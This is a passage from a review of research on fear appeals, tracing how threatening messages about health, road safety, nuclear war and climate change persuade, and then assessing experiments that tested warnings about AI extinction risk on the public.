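In *Threat appeals and persuasion*, Meczkowski, Dillard and Shen later applied the same approach to dental health, the subject of the 1953 lectures. A peaked fear curve predicted a change in people's intention to floss, and a flatter one did not. The curve predicted persuasion equally well in people who are generally more sensitive to threats and in those who are less sensitive. This makes it harder to read much into the difference between students who did and didn't fear needles.

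*Threat Appeals*, a colonoscopy study by Dillard, Li and Huang, is the most direct evidence that both shapes are real, because the same 259 participants produced both the straight line between people and the inverted U within them.

Dillard and colleagues' experiment with 418 people also supports the within-person relation, and suggests what in a message produces the curve. The inverted-U pattern of fear predicted intention to have a colonoscopy. Readers' sense of being at risk and their belief that screening works both influenced intention through the curve, but the severity of the disease and their confidence in being able to get screened did not. This is close to Bigsby and Albarracín's pooled result for the two kinds of efficacy. People plausibly feel relieved when they learn there is an effective test, even if they haven't worked out how to book one.

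*Putting the fear back again and within individuals* (Shen, 2017), the study closest to Janis's worry about avoidance, tested tobacco warning labels in a web experiment with 454 people. Those whose fear rose and then fell were more persuaded and showed fewer of what Shen calls maladaptive responses. The reverse was true of those whose fear rose steadily, as Janis would have expected.

Smokers differ before they read the message, though, and the researchers couldn't assign anyone a fear curve. A smoker who already wants to quit may feel relieved on reading that quitting works, while one who has given up trying may feel worse. The first would then have an inverted-U curve and a stronger intention to quit, even if the relief didn't affect intention. The flu study has the same problem with attitude, which the students rated only once, after the message. The flu and floss studies also measured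 the change in intention, which helps but doesn't remove every such difference. Within-person studies still end by comparing different people to see whose attitude or intention ended up higher.

### Road-safety films

Rossiter and Thornton came closer to assigning people a fear curve, because they showed them different films. They had young drivers watch seven anti-speeding advertisements while turning a dial between tension and relief, and a computer recorded the dial ten times a second. They then chose two of the advertisements for an experiment on driving. Tension rose and stayed high during "Trike", in which a child on a tricycle steers into the street and a speeding driver hits him. It rose and fell twice during "Pizza", in which a speeding car hits a pedestrian, a surgeon explains the injury, the crash repeats in slow motion and the surgeon asks drivers to slow down.

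Participants in the second experiment watched one of the films once a week for three weeks, then took a video driving test with six scenes that measured whether they would speed up or slow down. According to Shen and Dillard, people who had seen either film chose to drive more slowly than a control group. Rossiter and Thornton reported that the film with relief lowered the speeds people chose from the start, while the film without relief raised them at first, lowered them only after heavy repetition, and even then didn't lower them as far.

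They suggested that repeated viewing turns a shock into something like fear and relief, because viewers know what is coming. The dial ratings fit this, since tension near the end of "Trike" began to fall on the second and third viewings. But "Pizza", unlike "Trike", also has a surgeon, an explanation and explicit advice, and any of these could slow people down without causing relief.

*The Effectiveness of Threat-only messages versus Threat-and-Efficacy Messages in Anti-Speeding Advertisements* partly addressed this problem by testing two versions of each of four anti-speeding advertisements, one with a recommendation to slow down and one without. Twenty drivers aged 17 to 28 watched each version, and another 20 saw an unrelated advertisement. Drivers chose lower speeds after the versions with the recommendation. This is better evidence than the comparison of "Trike" with "Pizza", although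 the advice may have worked by informing people rather than by calming them. The 20 drivers per film were also divided between men and women and between speeders and others, so the results for any one group are very uncertain.

Sorting films by whether they relieve the fear they cause may explain the poor record of road-safety advertising. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear*, pooled experiments and found that threatening messages raised fear a great deal (a correlation of 0.64) but had almost no effect on driving (0.03). Algie and Rossiter (2010), in *Fear patterns*, recorded young drivers' reactions to 12 road-safety commercials and distinguished films that relieve fear, films that partly relieve it and films that only frighten. If many of the pooled films only frightened people, some of the others could have worked even though the average effect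 was near zero. It is equally possible that short films rarely change how people drive.

### Changing the ending

The cleanest way to test relief is to frighten everyone in the same way, give them the same advice, and vary only how the ending feels. Siegenthaler, Ort and Fahr (2021), in *The influence of valence shifts in fear appeals on message processing*, did this with 252 people at a Swiss university. Everyone saw the same frightening scenes of stress at work, followed by recommendations such as sleeping more and silencing one's phone. The recommendations came with joyful music and bright colours for some people, and with frightening music and dark images for others. Participants moved a slider between unpleasant (0) and pleasant (100) as they watched.

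The brighter ending raised people's ratings of how they felt by 14.5 points on average, compared with 2.4 for the darker one. But people's intention to follow the advice barely correlated with which ending they saw (0.05) or how much their feelings improved (0.02). Siegenthaler and colleagues had predicted that the ending would work only indirectly, by making people more confident in the recommendations. They found this indirect effect only among highly stressed people, for whom the gain was 0.09 on a five-point scale.

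This result counts against the idea that feeling better is enough to persuade people. It counts less against the drive model, because both groups received the advice and may have felt some relief from it, and the slider measured pleasantness, not fear. The relief from a happy tune also differs from the relief of learning that a vaccine works. Still, this is one of the few tests by researchers who were not involved in the American work, and it found no average effect.

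Two more recent studies are also less favourable than the early ones. In *Quantifying Emotional Flow* (2023), 620 Americans read a message against sugary drinks while researchers tracked their fear and hope. The curves predicted the message's effects only when both emotions changed markedly. If either stayed fairly flat, the effects were not distinguishable from zero. Fear that rises and falls may therefore need hope to change with it. *Awesome, Awful* (2024) compared environmental messages that took readers through a sequence of emotions with messages that didn't, and found similar intentions to share the message and similar support for policies.

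All the growth-curve studies of fear described here from 2014 to 2017 include Dillard or Shen as an author. The floss and colonoscopy studies measured intentions, and nobody seems to have fitted these curves and then counted vaccinations or screenings. The curves also rest on only three ratings of fear. In the flu experiment most students spent about four minutes on the threat and two on the advice, so a fright in the second minute could have passed before anyone asked about it. The equation also treats those two intervals as equal. Stopping people to ask about their fear might change what they feel, but Dillard and colleagues tested for such problems in the 418-person study and judged them negligible.

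### What this says about dose

Even if fear followed by relief persuades, a more frightening message doesn't necessarily persuade less. Suppose the ventilator leaflet raises a student's fear from 0 to 3 before its passage on free vaccination brings the fear back to 0, while the milder leaflet raises it to 1 and back. The ventilator leaflet produces the larger rise and the larger relief. If a larger rise and fall in fear goes with more persuasion, the health service should print the ventilator leaflet.

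The drive model predicts a downturn in persuasion only when the extra fear remains after people read the advice. In the flu experiment, the high-threat message frightened students more than the low-threat one, but both groups reported similar levels of fear after reading the same passage on vaccination. These students could get a free injection on campus, so the advice could easily reassure them. A stronger threat or a weaker remedy might have left them tense, but testing that would require at least three levels of threat and repeated fear ratings. None of the growth-curve studies above seems to have had both.

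Even after his within-person studies, Dillard recommended more frightening messages in an SPSP article he wrote with Li. The results are compatible with that advice, provided the writer puts the remedy after the threat and makes it good enough to calm the people the threat has frightened.

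## Whether findings on health carry over to collective catastrophe

Dillard's advice to frighten people more assumes there is a remedy that can calm them. Someone who warns of human extinction from AI has nothing like a free flu injection to offer. Such warnings differ in other ways from the messages psychologists usually study, and some of those differences favor stronger fear while others count against it.

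### How an extinction warning differs

Smokers can tell themselves they will be the exception, one of the defences Stuteville described, but that defence doesn't work against a warning that everyone could die. Readers can still deny the danger or joke about it. Denial may be easier for them than for smokers, because human extinction has never happened and there are no photographs or death rates to show. Higbee suggested that people also see worse outcomes as less likely, which would make an extinction warning especially hard to believe.

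Readers also can't protect themselves by acting alone. Calling a member of parliament is easy, so self-efficacy may be high, but response efficacy is low because one call will almost certainly not prevent a catastrophe. Bigsby and Albarracín found that the only efficacy information that reliably made a difference was assurance that the remedy works. The writer can say that the remedy works if enough people support it, but then readers have to believe that strangers will do their part.

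The remedy for AI extinction risk is political, which could make warnings more or less persuasive. Supporting a treaty in a survey requires no personal sacrifice, so most people have less reason to be defensive than a smoker does. But they may dislike the treaty for reasons unrelated to the danger, or agree about the danger and prefer a different policy.

Campaigners repeat extinction warnings for years, whereas most experimenters show people one message once. Tannenbaum and colleagues list three experiments that compared single with repeated exposure, and in all three the frightening message did worse with repetition. Its effect fell from 0.37 to 0.10 in Horowitz's 1969 experiment and from −0.99 to −1.23 in one by Skilbeck and colleagues. In Kirscht and Haefner's, it was 0.22 after one exposure, 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. The samples had between 27 and 60 people each, so all of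 these drops could be due to chance. Rossiter and Thornton found the reverse with their speeding film that offered no relief, which slowed drivers down only after heavy repetition. A handful of exposures is a poor guide to the effect of years of warnings.

### What "more dire" can mean

A writer can make an extinction warning more or less dire in at least five ways, and can adjust each one separately. The examples in the table are invented.

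| Dial | Milder | More dire |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deaths | "could kill many people" | "could kill everyone" |
| Stated probability | "a small chance" | "more likely than not" |
| Date | "some time this century" | "within five years" |
| Vividness | one abstract sentence | a story about a family's last day |
| Remedy | describes a treaty that could prevent it | mentions no way out |

The first dial, the size of the harm, is at its maximum in any extinction warning, because a warning that AI could kill a million people is not an extinction warning. So arguments about how dire extinction warnings should be are mostly about the other four dials. Someone could, for instance, want the probability stated bluntly and still think the story about the family is a mistake.

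Health experiments often change several of these features at once. The high-threat flu message, for example, was both more vivid and more personal, so if it had failed, nobody could have known which change was responsible.

Naming an early date in a warning also carries a risk that a single experiment can't detect. If the date passes without the catastrophe, people will know the warning was wrong, so the writer may persuade more people now but lose their trust later.

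### What the 2015 meta-analysis offers

Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted their 248 samples by topic. The 13 on the environment or society had an average effect of 0.24, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45, and the 43 on topics other than health averaged 0.31. Both averages are close to the 0.29 for all samples, so there is no sign that fear stops working outside health. But the interval for the 13 samples is wide enough that messages about the environment or society could have almost no effect. Many of the topics in this group are also probably much milder than the end of humanity.

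Their results on severity and susceptibility are more directly relevant to extinction warnings. Extinction is the most severe outcome possible, and because it would kill everyone, a reader's susceptibility is the probability that it happens. The table shows how well frightening messages worked depending on which of the two the experimenters had raised.

| Raised in the frightening message | Samples | Effect (d) | Interval |
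|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 125 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 |
| Susceptibility only | 20 | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 |
| Both | 78 | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| Neither | 17 | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 |

Raising severity alone reliably improved attitudes and intentions, but the interval for behaviour included zero (−0.08 to 0.42). Raising severity and susceptibility together improved all three. This suggests that a warning that everyone might die, if it gives no indication of how likely that is, could change people's opinions more than their actions. The evidence is indirect, because the four rows come from different experiments and the susceptibility messages mostly told people about their personal risk of a disease, and none gave a probability for the end of the world.

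Of the 248 frightening messages, 89 explicitly mentioned death. Terror management theory, which concerns how people cope with knowing they will die, predicts that such messages do better after a delay, because people at first push the thought of death away and only later respond in ways that might help the message. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't. When they measured it more than two weeks later, the averages were 0.35 and 0.46.

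Messages that mentioned death were probably associated with weaker immediate effects than messages that didn't. The difference between the two same-day averages is 0.18, with an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.33. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that mentioning death made no difference because the intervals for the two averages overlap (0.04 to 0.27 with death mentioned, 0.25 to 0.44 without), but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the averages is reliable. Mentioning death may not be the cause, since messages that do so may also concern harder topics, such as dangerous driving.

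The lowest average in their main tables, −0.11, comes from 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem. The interval (−0.41 to 0.18) includes zero, so this isn't clear evidence that such messages backfire. If the pattern is real, engineers who are proud of building AI might be among the hardest people to persuade with an extinction warning.

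### Threats to the listener, the family and the nation

An extinction warning can emphasize the danger to the reader, the reader's children or humanity as a whole. Powell's *The effect of anxiety-arousing messages* (1965) compared strong and mild messages that threatened the listener, his family or the nation. Tannenbaum and colleagues report the results as effects on attitude, measured the same day. All the participants were men, and the messages mentioned death but included no efficacy statement.

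The stronger message did worse when it threatened the listener (−0.52), better when it threatened his family (0.84), and about the same when it threatened the nation (0.01). These figures come from only 28, 28 and 24 people respectively, so the intervals extend about 0.75 to 0.8 either side. The result for the nation is therefore compatible with a large gain or a large loss. Only the difference between the results for the listener and his family is too large for chance to explain easily.

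The threat of death to a whole nation suggests that Powell's messages were about war, though neither the paper's title nor Tannenbaum and colleagues' list gives their topic. Powell's references also include Hewgill and Miller's experiment from the same year, which concerned nuclear war. According to Florida International University's *The Use Of Fear Appeals*, Hewgill and Miller played a recorded interview to 90 members of a parent-teacher association in Flint, Michigan. The speaker, introduced as either a professor of nuclear research or a high-school student, argued for community fallout shelters instead of family ones. The more frightening version added 13 statements about injury or death to the listener's spouse and children.

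This is perhaps the closest early experiment to an extinction warning, since the danger was nuclear war and the remedy was something a town has to build together. The frightening version persuaded more when it came from the professor. When it came from the student, it made no difference, but it also didn't reliably make people more anxious, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of fear.

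A later experiment by Keller and Block (1996), which Tannenbaum and colleagues also list, fits part of Powell's pattern. The frightening message had almost no effect when it referred to the reader (−0.01) and a large effect when it referred to someone else (0.84). Together these results are weak evidence that fear for other people provokes less defensiveness than fear for oneself. They don't show whether this holds for billions of strangers, and Powell's near-zero result for the nation is a reason to doubt it.

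### The Day After

In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack that focused on Lawrence, Kansas. According to GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), more than 100 million Americans watched. The size of that audience makes the film one of the best natural tests of a frightening message about a shared danger, though researchers could not choose who saw it.

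Efficacy theories suggested that the film would discourage people. Steyaert (1985) predicted that it would weaken viewers' intention to work against nuclear war, because it would frighten them without offering a clear way to remove the threat.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. People's emotions about nuclear war became more passive. They rated their chances of surviving one as lower, had less wish to survive it, and were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent it. But they were more likely to intend to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

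This fits poorly with the view that people control their fear instead of the danger when they see no way out. Respondents' sense of efficacy fell, but their intention to act rose. One explanation is that people can join a political cause out of duty or anger even when they doubt it will succeed, which would make political action unlike a health habit such as flossing. However, people don't always act on their intentions, and the survey didn't measure what respondents went on to do.

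The survey also can't separate the film's effects from those of other events that month. Many of the changes appeared in people who hadn't watched, which Schofield and Pavelchak attributed to the controversy around the broadcast. But the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, which could just as easily have worried people.

Other evidence points to smaller effects. The dissertation *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* reports no effect on attitudes or behaviour from seeing the film. People who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch it, so a simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers would exaggerate how much the film encouraged people to act. According to a University of Chicago master's thesis by a different Powell, polls show that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982 and was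 already declining when the film appeared, and the film did not reverse the decline.

Ronald Reagan, who saw the film before the public did, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", as Mental Floss reports. He concluded that America had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and ensure that there was never a nuclear war. Many antinuclear campaigners would have drawn a different lesson from the same film. Fear of flu rarely leads to such different responses, because few people who fear it choose an alternative to the vaccine. Someone frightened of AI could support a pause in its development or want their own country to build it first.

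### Climate messages and the belief in a just world

Climate change and AI extinction are both collective dangers whose main remedies are political. The experiment most often cited against dire climate warnings is Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They argued that many people need to believe the world is just, orderly and stable, and that when news of a catastrophe that will strike innocent people threatens this belief, they can protect the belief by denying the catastrophe. An extinction warning should provoke this reaction at least as strongly, since extinction would kill people regardless of what they deserve.

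In the first experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, 97 Berkeley students reported how strongly they believed in a just world and how sceptical they were about global warming. They then read a dire message that either did or didn't present the problem as solvable. Among those with a strong belief in a just world, the solvable version reduced scepticism and the unsolvable one increased it.

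In the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer first prompted some of the 45 volunteers to believe more strongly in a just world. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, everyone then watched two films by a charity, one of which showed a train speeding towards a small girl. Scepticism was 29% higher among those prompted to believe in a just world.

Feinberg and Willer recommended less apocalyptic messages, but neither of their experiments compared a more frightening warning with a less frightening one. The first changed whether the danger seemed solvable, and the second changed the audience's beliefs while showing everyone the same films. The experiments are better evidence for naming a remedy than for toning down the danger. ThinkProgress' *Why science-based dire warnings are an essential part of good climate messaging* also called the samples tiny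 and unrepresentative. With 45 people in two roughly equal groups, the estimated effect size could be off by about 0.6 in either direction.

Feinberg and Willer later took the same criticism seriously. With two colleagues, they called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021). Both also helped run a larger project, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which found limited evidence for three highly cited climate strategies in five replications with 3,216 people. The abstract doesn't say whether the dire message was one of the three.

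They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six improved several attitudes by one to four percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects varied little between political parties, so it is less likely that averages near zero came from large gains in one party cancelling out losses in the other.

Evidence that fear persuades people about climate change has proved just as fragile. In 2018, Skurka and colleagues reported that a frightening message increased people's sense of risk and their intention to take part in activism. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, and did not find these effects. FORRT's replication database entry, *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, lists the outcome as mixed because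 one finding about humour did replicate.

### The 63-country test

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is the largest experiment on a dire message about a collective danger. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 climate interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One intervention was a message meant to cause negative emotion. It told readers who worried only about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible", as quoted in an article on the website Resilience. Everyone then answered questions about belief, policy support and sharing, and had a chance to do tedious work that paid for planting trees.

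The gloomy message raised people's willingness to post climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, and did so even among people who generally didn't believe in climate change.

The gloomy message did much less for belief and policy support. Across all the interventions, the largest gain in belief was 2.3 points out of 100, from making climate change feel closer. The largest gain in policy support was 2.6 points, from writing a letter to a member of a future generation. The gloomy message didn't lower average policy support, but it did lower support among people whose initial belief was about 65 out of 100 or lower.

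This last result is the best evidence in this literature that a dire warning about a collective danger can backfire, because the comparison group had read no warning. But the researchers didn't measure belief before people read the message, so they had to estimate it. They also examined how 11 interventions affected four outcomes across the whole range of belief, and some patterns among so many results will be due to chance.

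If the result is right, it matters more for AI than for climate change. Average belief in climate change in the experiment was 85.7, so doubters were probably a minority. Many more people presumably doubt that AI could cause extinction, so a message that would be harmless on climate change might lose support for a campaigner warning about AI.

People who read the gloomy message also planted fewer trees than the control group. The message may have discouraged them, but it also took longer to read than most, so they may have had less patience left for the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five interventions increased tree planting, but the gloomy message did not.

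The results also differed by country. According to Norwegian SciTech News (2024), dire warnings were among the least effective interventions in Norway, while the letter to future generations was the most effective at raising support for climate measures.

For climate change, a message can increase sharing, leave average policy support unchanged and reduce effort. A campaigner's choice therefore depends on the goal. A gloomy message might spread awareness quickly but be a poor way to win votes from unconvinced people. These differences also make it harder to trust the 2015 meta-analysis's single score for all outcomes.

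### How far each shape has been tested

Telling a straight line, a plateau and an inverted U apart takes three doses of fear, and none of the studies of nuclear war or climate change described above had three. *The Day After* was a single film, and Vlasceanu and colleagues compared one gloomy message with none. Hewgill and Miller, and apparently Powell, compared two doses. None of the 21 three-dose samples behind the plateau result appears to concern a danger to a whole society. The larger samples concerned roundworms, drugs, dental hygiene and speeding.

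Research on collective dangers doesn't establish that extinction warnings have a best level of fear, or that more fear is always better. Researchers also can't take the relationship between fear and persuasion found in health studies and adjust it, because they don't know which differences between the two kinds of danger matter. Political warnings should meet less resistance than warnings about smoking if people resist frightening messages mainly to protect a habit, but more if they resist mainly because they feel helpless.

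The other two positions have been tested slightly better. Feinberg and Willer's first experiment supports the idea that a warning needs a remedy, but it was small, and the survey after *The Day After* found that people's intentions to act rose even as they felt less able to help. *Awesome, Awful*, the 2024 experiment with environmental messages, is the closest test of the claim that fear should rise and then fall within each person. It found no clear advantage for a planned sequence of emotions.

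## What experiments on AI extinction messages have found

Researchers have been testing extinction warnings on the public since at least 2023. Most tests compare one warning with no warning or with a message about something else, so they are better evidence of whether extinction warnings work at all than of how dire the warnings should be.

### Before and after a warning

The simplest test is to ask people how likely extinction is before and after they see a warning. Alexia Georgiadis did this for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers. According to *Paper Summary*, a 2023 post about her study, she ran ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch adults. Every participant read a news article or watched a video, such as a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race. On average, people put the chance that AI would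 cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

Georgiadis also asked people to list events that could cause extinction, and counted the warning as effective if they ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. By that measure, it worked on 40% of people on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. This is an easy test to pass, because someone who has just watched a video about AI is likely to think of AI. The study also had no group that watched something unrelated, so some of the rise may come from people guessing which answer the researcher wanted. Georgiadis didn't check how long the effect lasted.

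In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a longer warning. They mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, but they also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. One passage compared the power AI may soon have to that of nuclear weapons. After reading the packet, people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

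Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive for questions about humans losing control of AI. That is surprising because those questions relate most directly to extinction, but 97 people may be too few to detect a small change.

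The result on safety testing is also weaker than it looks. Hou and colleagues asked one set of questions about testing before the reading and a different set after it, in the same order for everyone, so part of the change could come from the questions. The question about AI's effect on society doesn't have this problem. They assigned people to packets at random but compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, which was enough for their purpose of checking that one reading session could change opinions at all.

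### An evening at Harvard

Few messages are as dire as the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares presented its argument at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at the beginning and end.

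About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or permanently disempower humanity, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median rose from the 40–60% band to 60–80%. Most people (54 of 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

The audience was already unusually worried. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question that did not assume unimpeded development. Before the event, 93% of the 89 agreed with a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Afterwards, 96% agreed. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement.

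How much people changed their estimates depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing before. The drop among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The rest of the pattern suggests that a dire argument most affects people who haven't heard it before. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when the discussion may have changed how much people thought they had known.

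The survey can't rule out that very dire warnings cause defensive avoidance among much of the public, because anyone who reacts to a frightening title by avoiding the subject would have stayed at home. It also had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the paper. His authorship doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to want someone else to repeat the survey.

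### Extinction headlines and present harms

A common objection to extinction warnings is that they distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in 2024 in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split evenly between the United States and Britain.

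Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with its opening text, about extinction and other catastrophes from AI, about its present harms, or about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

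The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The P-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some would appear to be supported by chance.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
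| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
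| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Compared with a control group that saw no headlines, people who saw the extinction headlines rated catastrophe as more possible by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which counts against backfire. If anything, the headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing present harms. Respondents in every group of the third experiment still thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

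The only sign of distraction is the −0.42 in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought the impact of present harms would be smaller. The third experiment didn't reproduce this, and the two results differ by more than chance would easily explain. They may differ because people rated one statement about present harms in the second experiment and several in the third. A simple average of the two changes is about −0.15 on a ten-point scale, so any distraction from extinction headlines is probably small.

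These ratings also leave part of the objection untested, because a reader can worry about two dangers at once but a parliamentary committee has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI in human terms, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding weakens the claim about individuals but considers the effect on funding and regulators' attention an open question. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

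The experiments don't test how dire a warning should be. The headlines about present harms and those about extinction differed in only one feature a writer can adjust, the size of the harm, and they also differed in subject.

### Fear, hope and a mixture of both

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger ran the experiment most relevant to tone. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles she had written about AI. All three explained that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or if they got out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

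Participants rated the level of risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised these ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among those who read the fear article, 9% rated the risk of extinction 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The fear article also cut the share who answered 1 to a third of the share in the control group.

Roniger then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was higher after each of the three articles than in the control group, and highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles could have been due to chance. With about 300 people per group, the experiment couldn't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. The fear article increased support for a six-month pause on some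 AI development more than the other articles did.

She also asked readers which emotions the article had made them feel. Those who felt more fear supported both policies more, and those who felt more hope supported the pause less. One explanation is that the hope article described efforts already under way, which might make a pause seem unnecessary. If so, the choice of remedy in a frightening message matters more than some readings of Witte's model might suggest. Readers who come to believe in a different remedy may feel better and stop supporting the one the writer wants.

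The hope article seems to have done well on regulation partly because readers believed regulation would work. This fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that assurance about the remedy persuades people. But people who already favoured regulation were presumably more likely to think it would work, so their support could have caused the belief instead.

The mixed article resembles the sequence of fear followed by relief that Shen and Dillard recommend testing. It didn't do best on perceived risk or support for a pause, and it did about as well as the other two on regulation. This isn't a strong test of their theory because Roniger used only one article for each tone and didn't track readers' fear while they read. She acknowledged that the articles certainly differed in other ways and that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

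As with the gloomy climate message, the best choice depends on the goal. A campaigner who wants people to take the risk seriously would choose the fear article, while one who wants a regulator might choose the hope article. A group can also see more risk without supporting more regulation. Roniger notes that Republicans already rated the risks higher than other Americans did but supported regulation less.

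In another experiment, researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about an AI risk, such as a deepfake or a chemical weapon designed with AI. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other described the scale of the problem in statistics. Both raised concern, but the story about a victim raised it slightly more, by 0.06 points, apparently because readers found it more vivid. None of the stories was about extinction, which would be harder to present this way because it has no victims yet.

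### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Campaigners who worry about extinction could talk about jobs instead, and hope that the resulting rules also make catastrophe less likely. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared the two approaches for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction.

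The study used maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random. They picked the message most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely to. A message scores above zero if people pick it as most likely more often than as least likely, below zero if they do the reverse, and zero if they pick it equally often as each.

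Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately. People more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and extinction as the least persuasive, and extinction came last. The mental health average would have been zero without one unpopular message about a chatbot therapist, so a theme's score can depend heavily on how well written its three messages are.

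Trippenbach and colleagues describe extinction as the weakest theme across all demographic groups, which slightly overstates their result. It came last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The larger problem is that the method only ranks messages against one another. If a message about jobs would persuade 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 10, extinction could come last. It could also come last if it persuaded nobody or put people off signing. Without a group that read no message, the test can't show backfire, so it doesn't contradict the experiments in which extinction warnings raised concern. It also measured what people thought would persuade them, not whether they signed.

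Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor score. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth and so misjudge how fast AI could improve, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unrelated to their own lives. The researchers concede that no experiment has directly shown that these processes affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

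Their own results count somewhat against the first explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction and about children both did better than messages about extinction, though both themes also involved death. Weapons of mass destruction kill people, and in focus groups the theme of children made participants think of teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. The third explanation fits better, because most people can easily imagine losing a job or a child. The test varied the subject of the message, though, so it can't show whether a milder extinction warning would have done better than a dire one.

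### Too frightening or too hard to believe?

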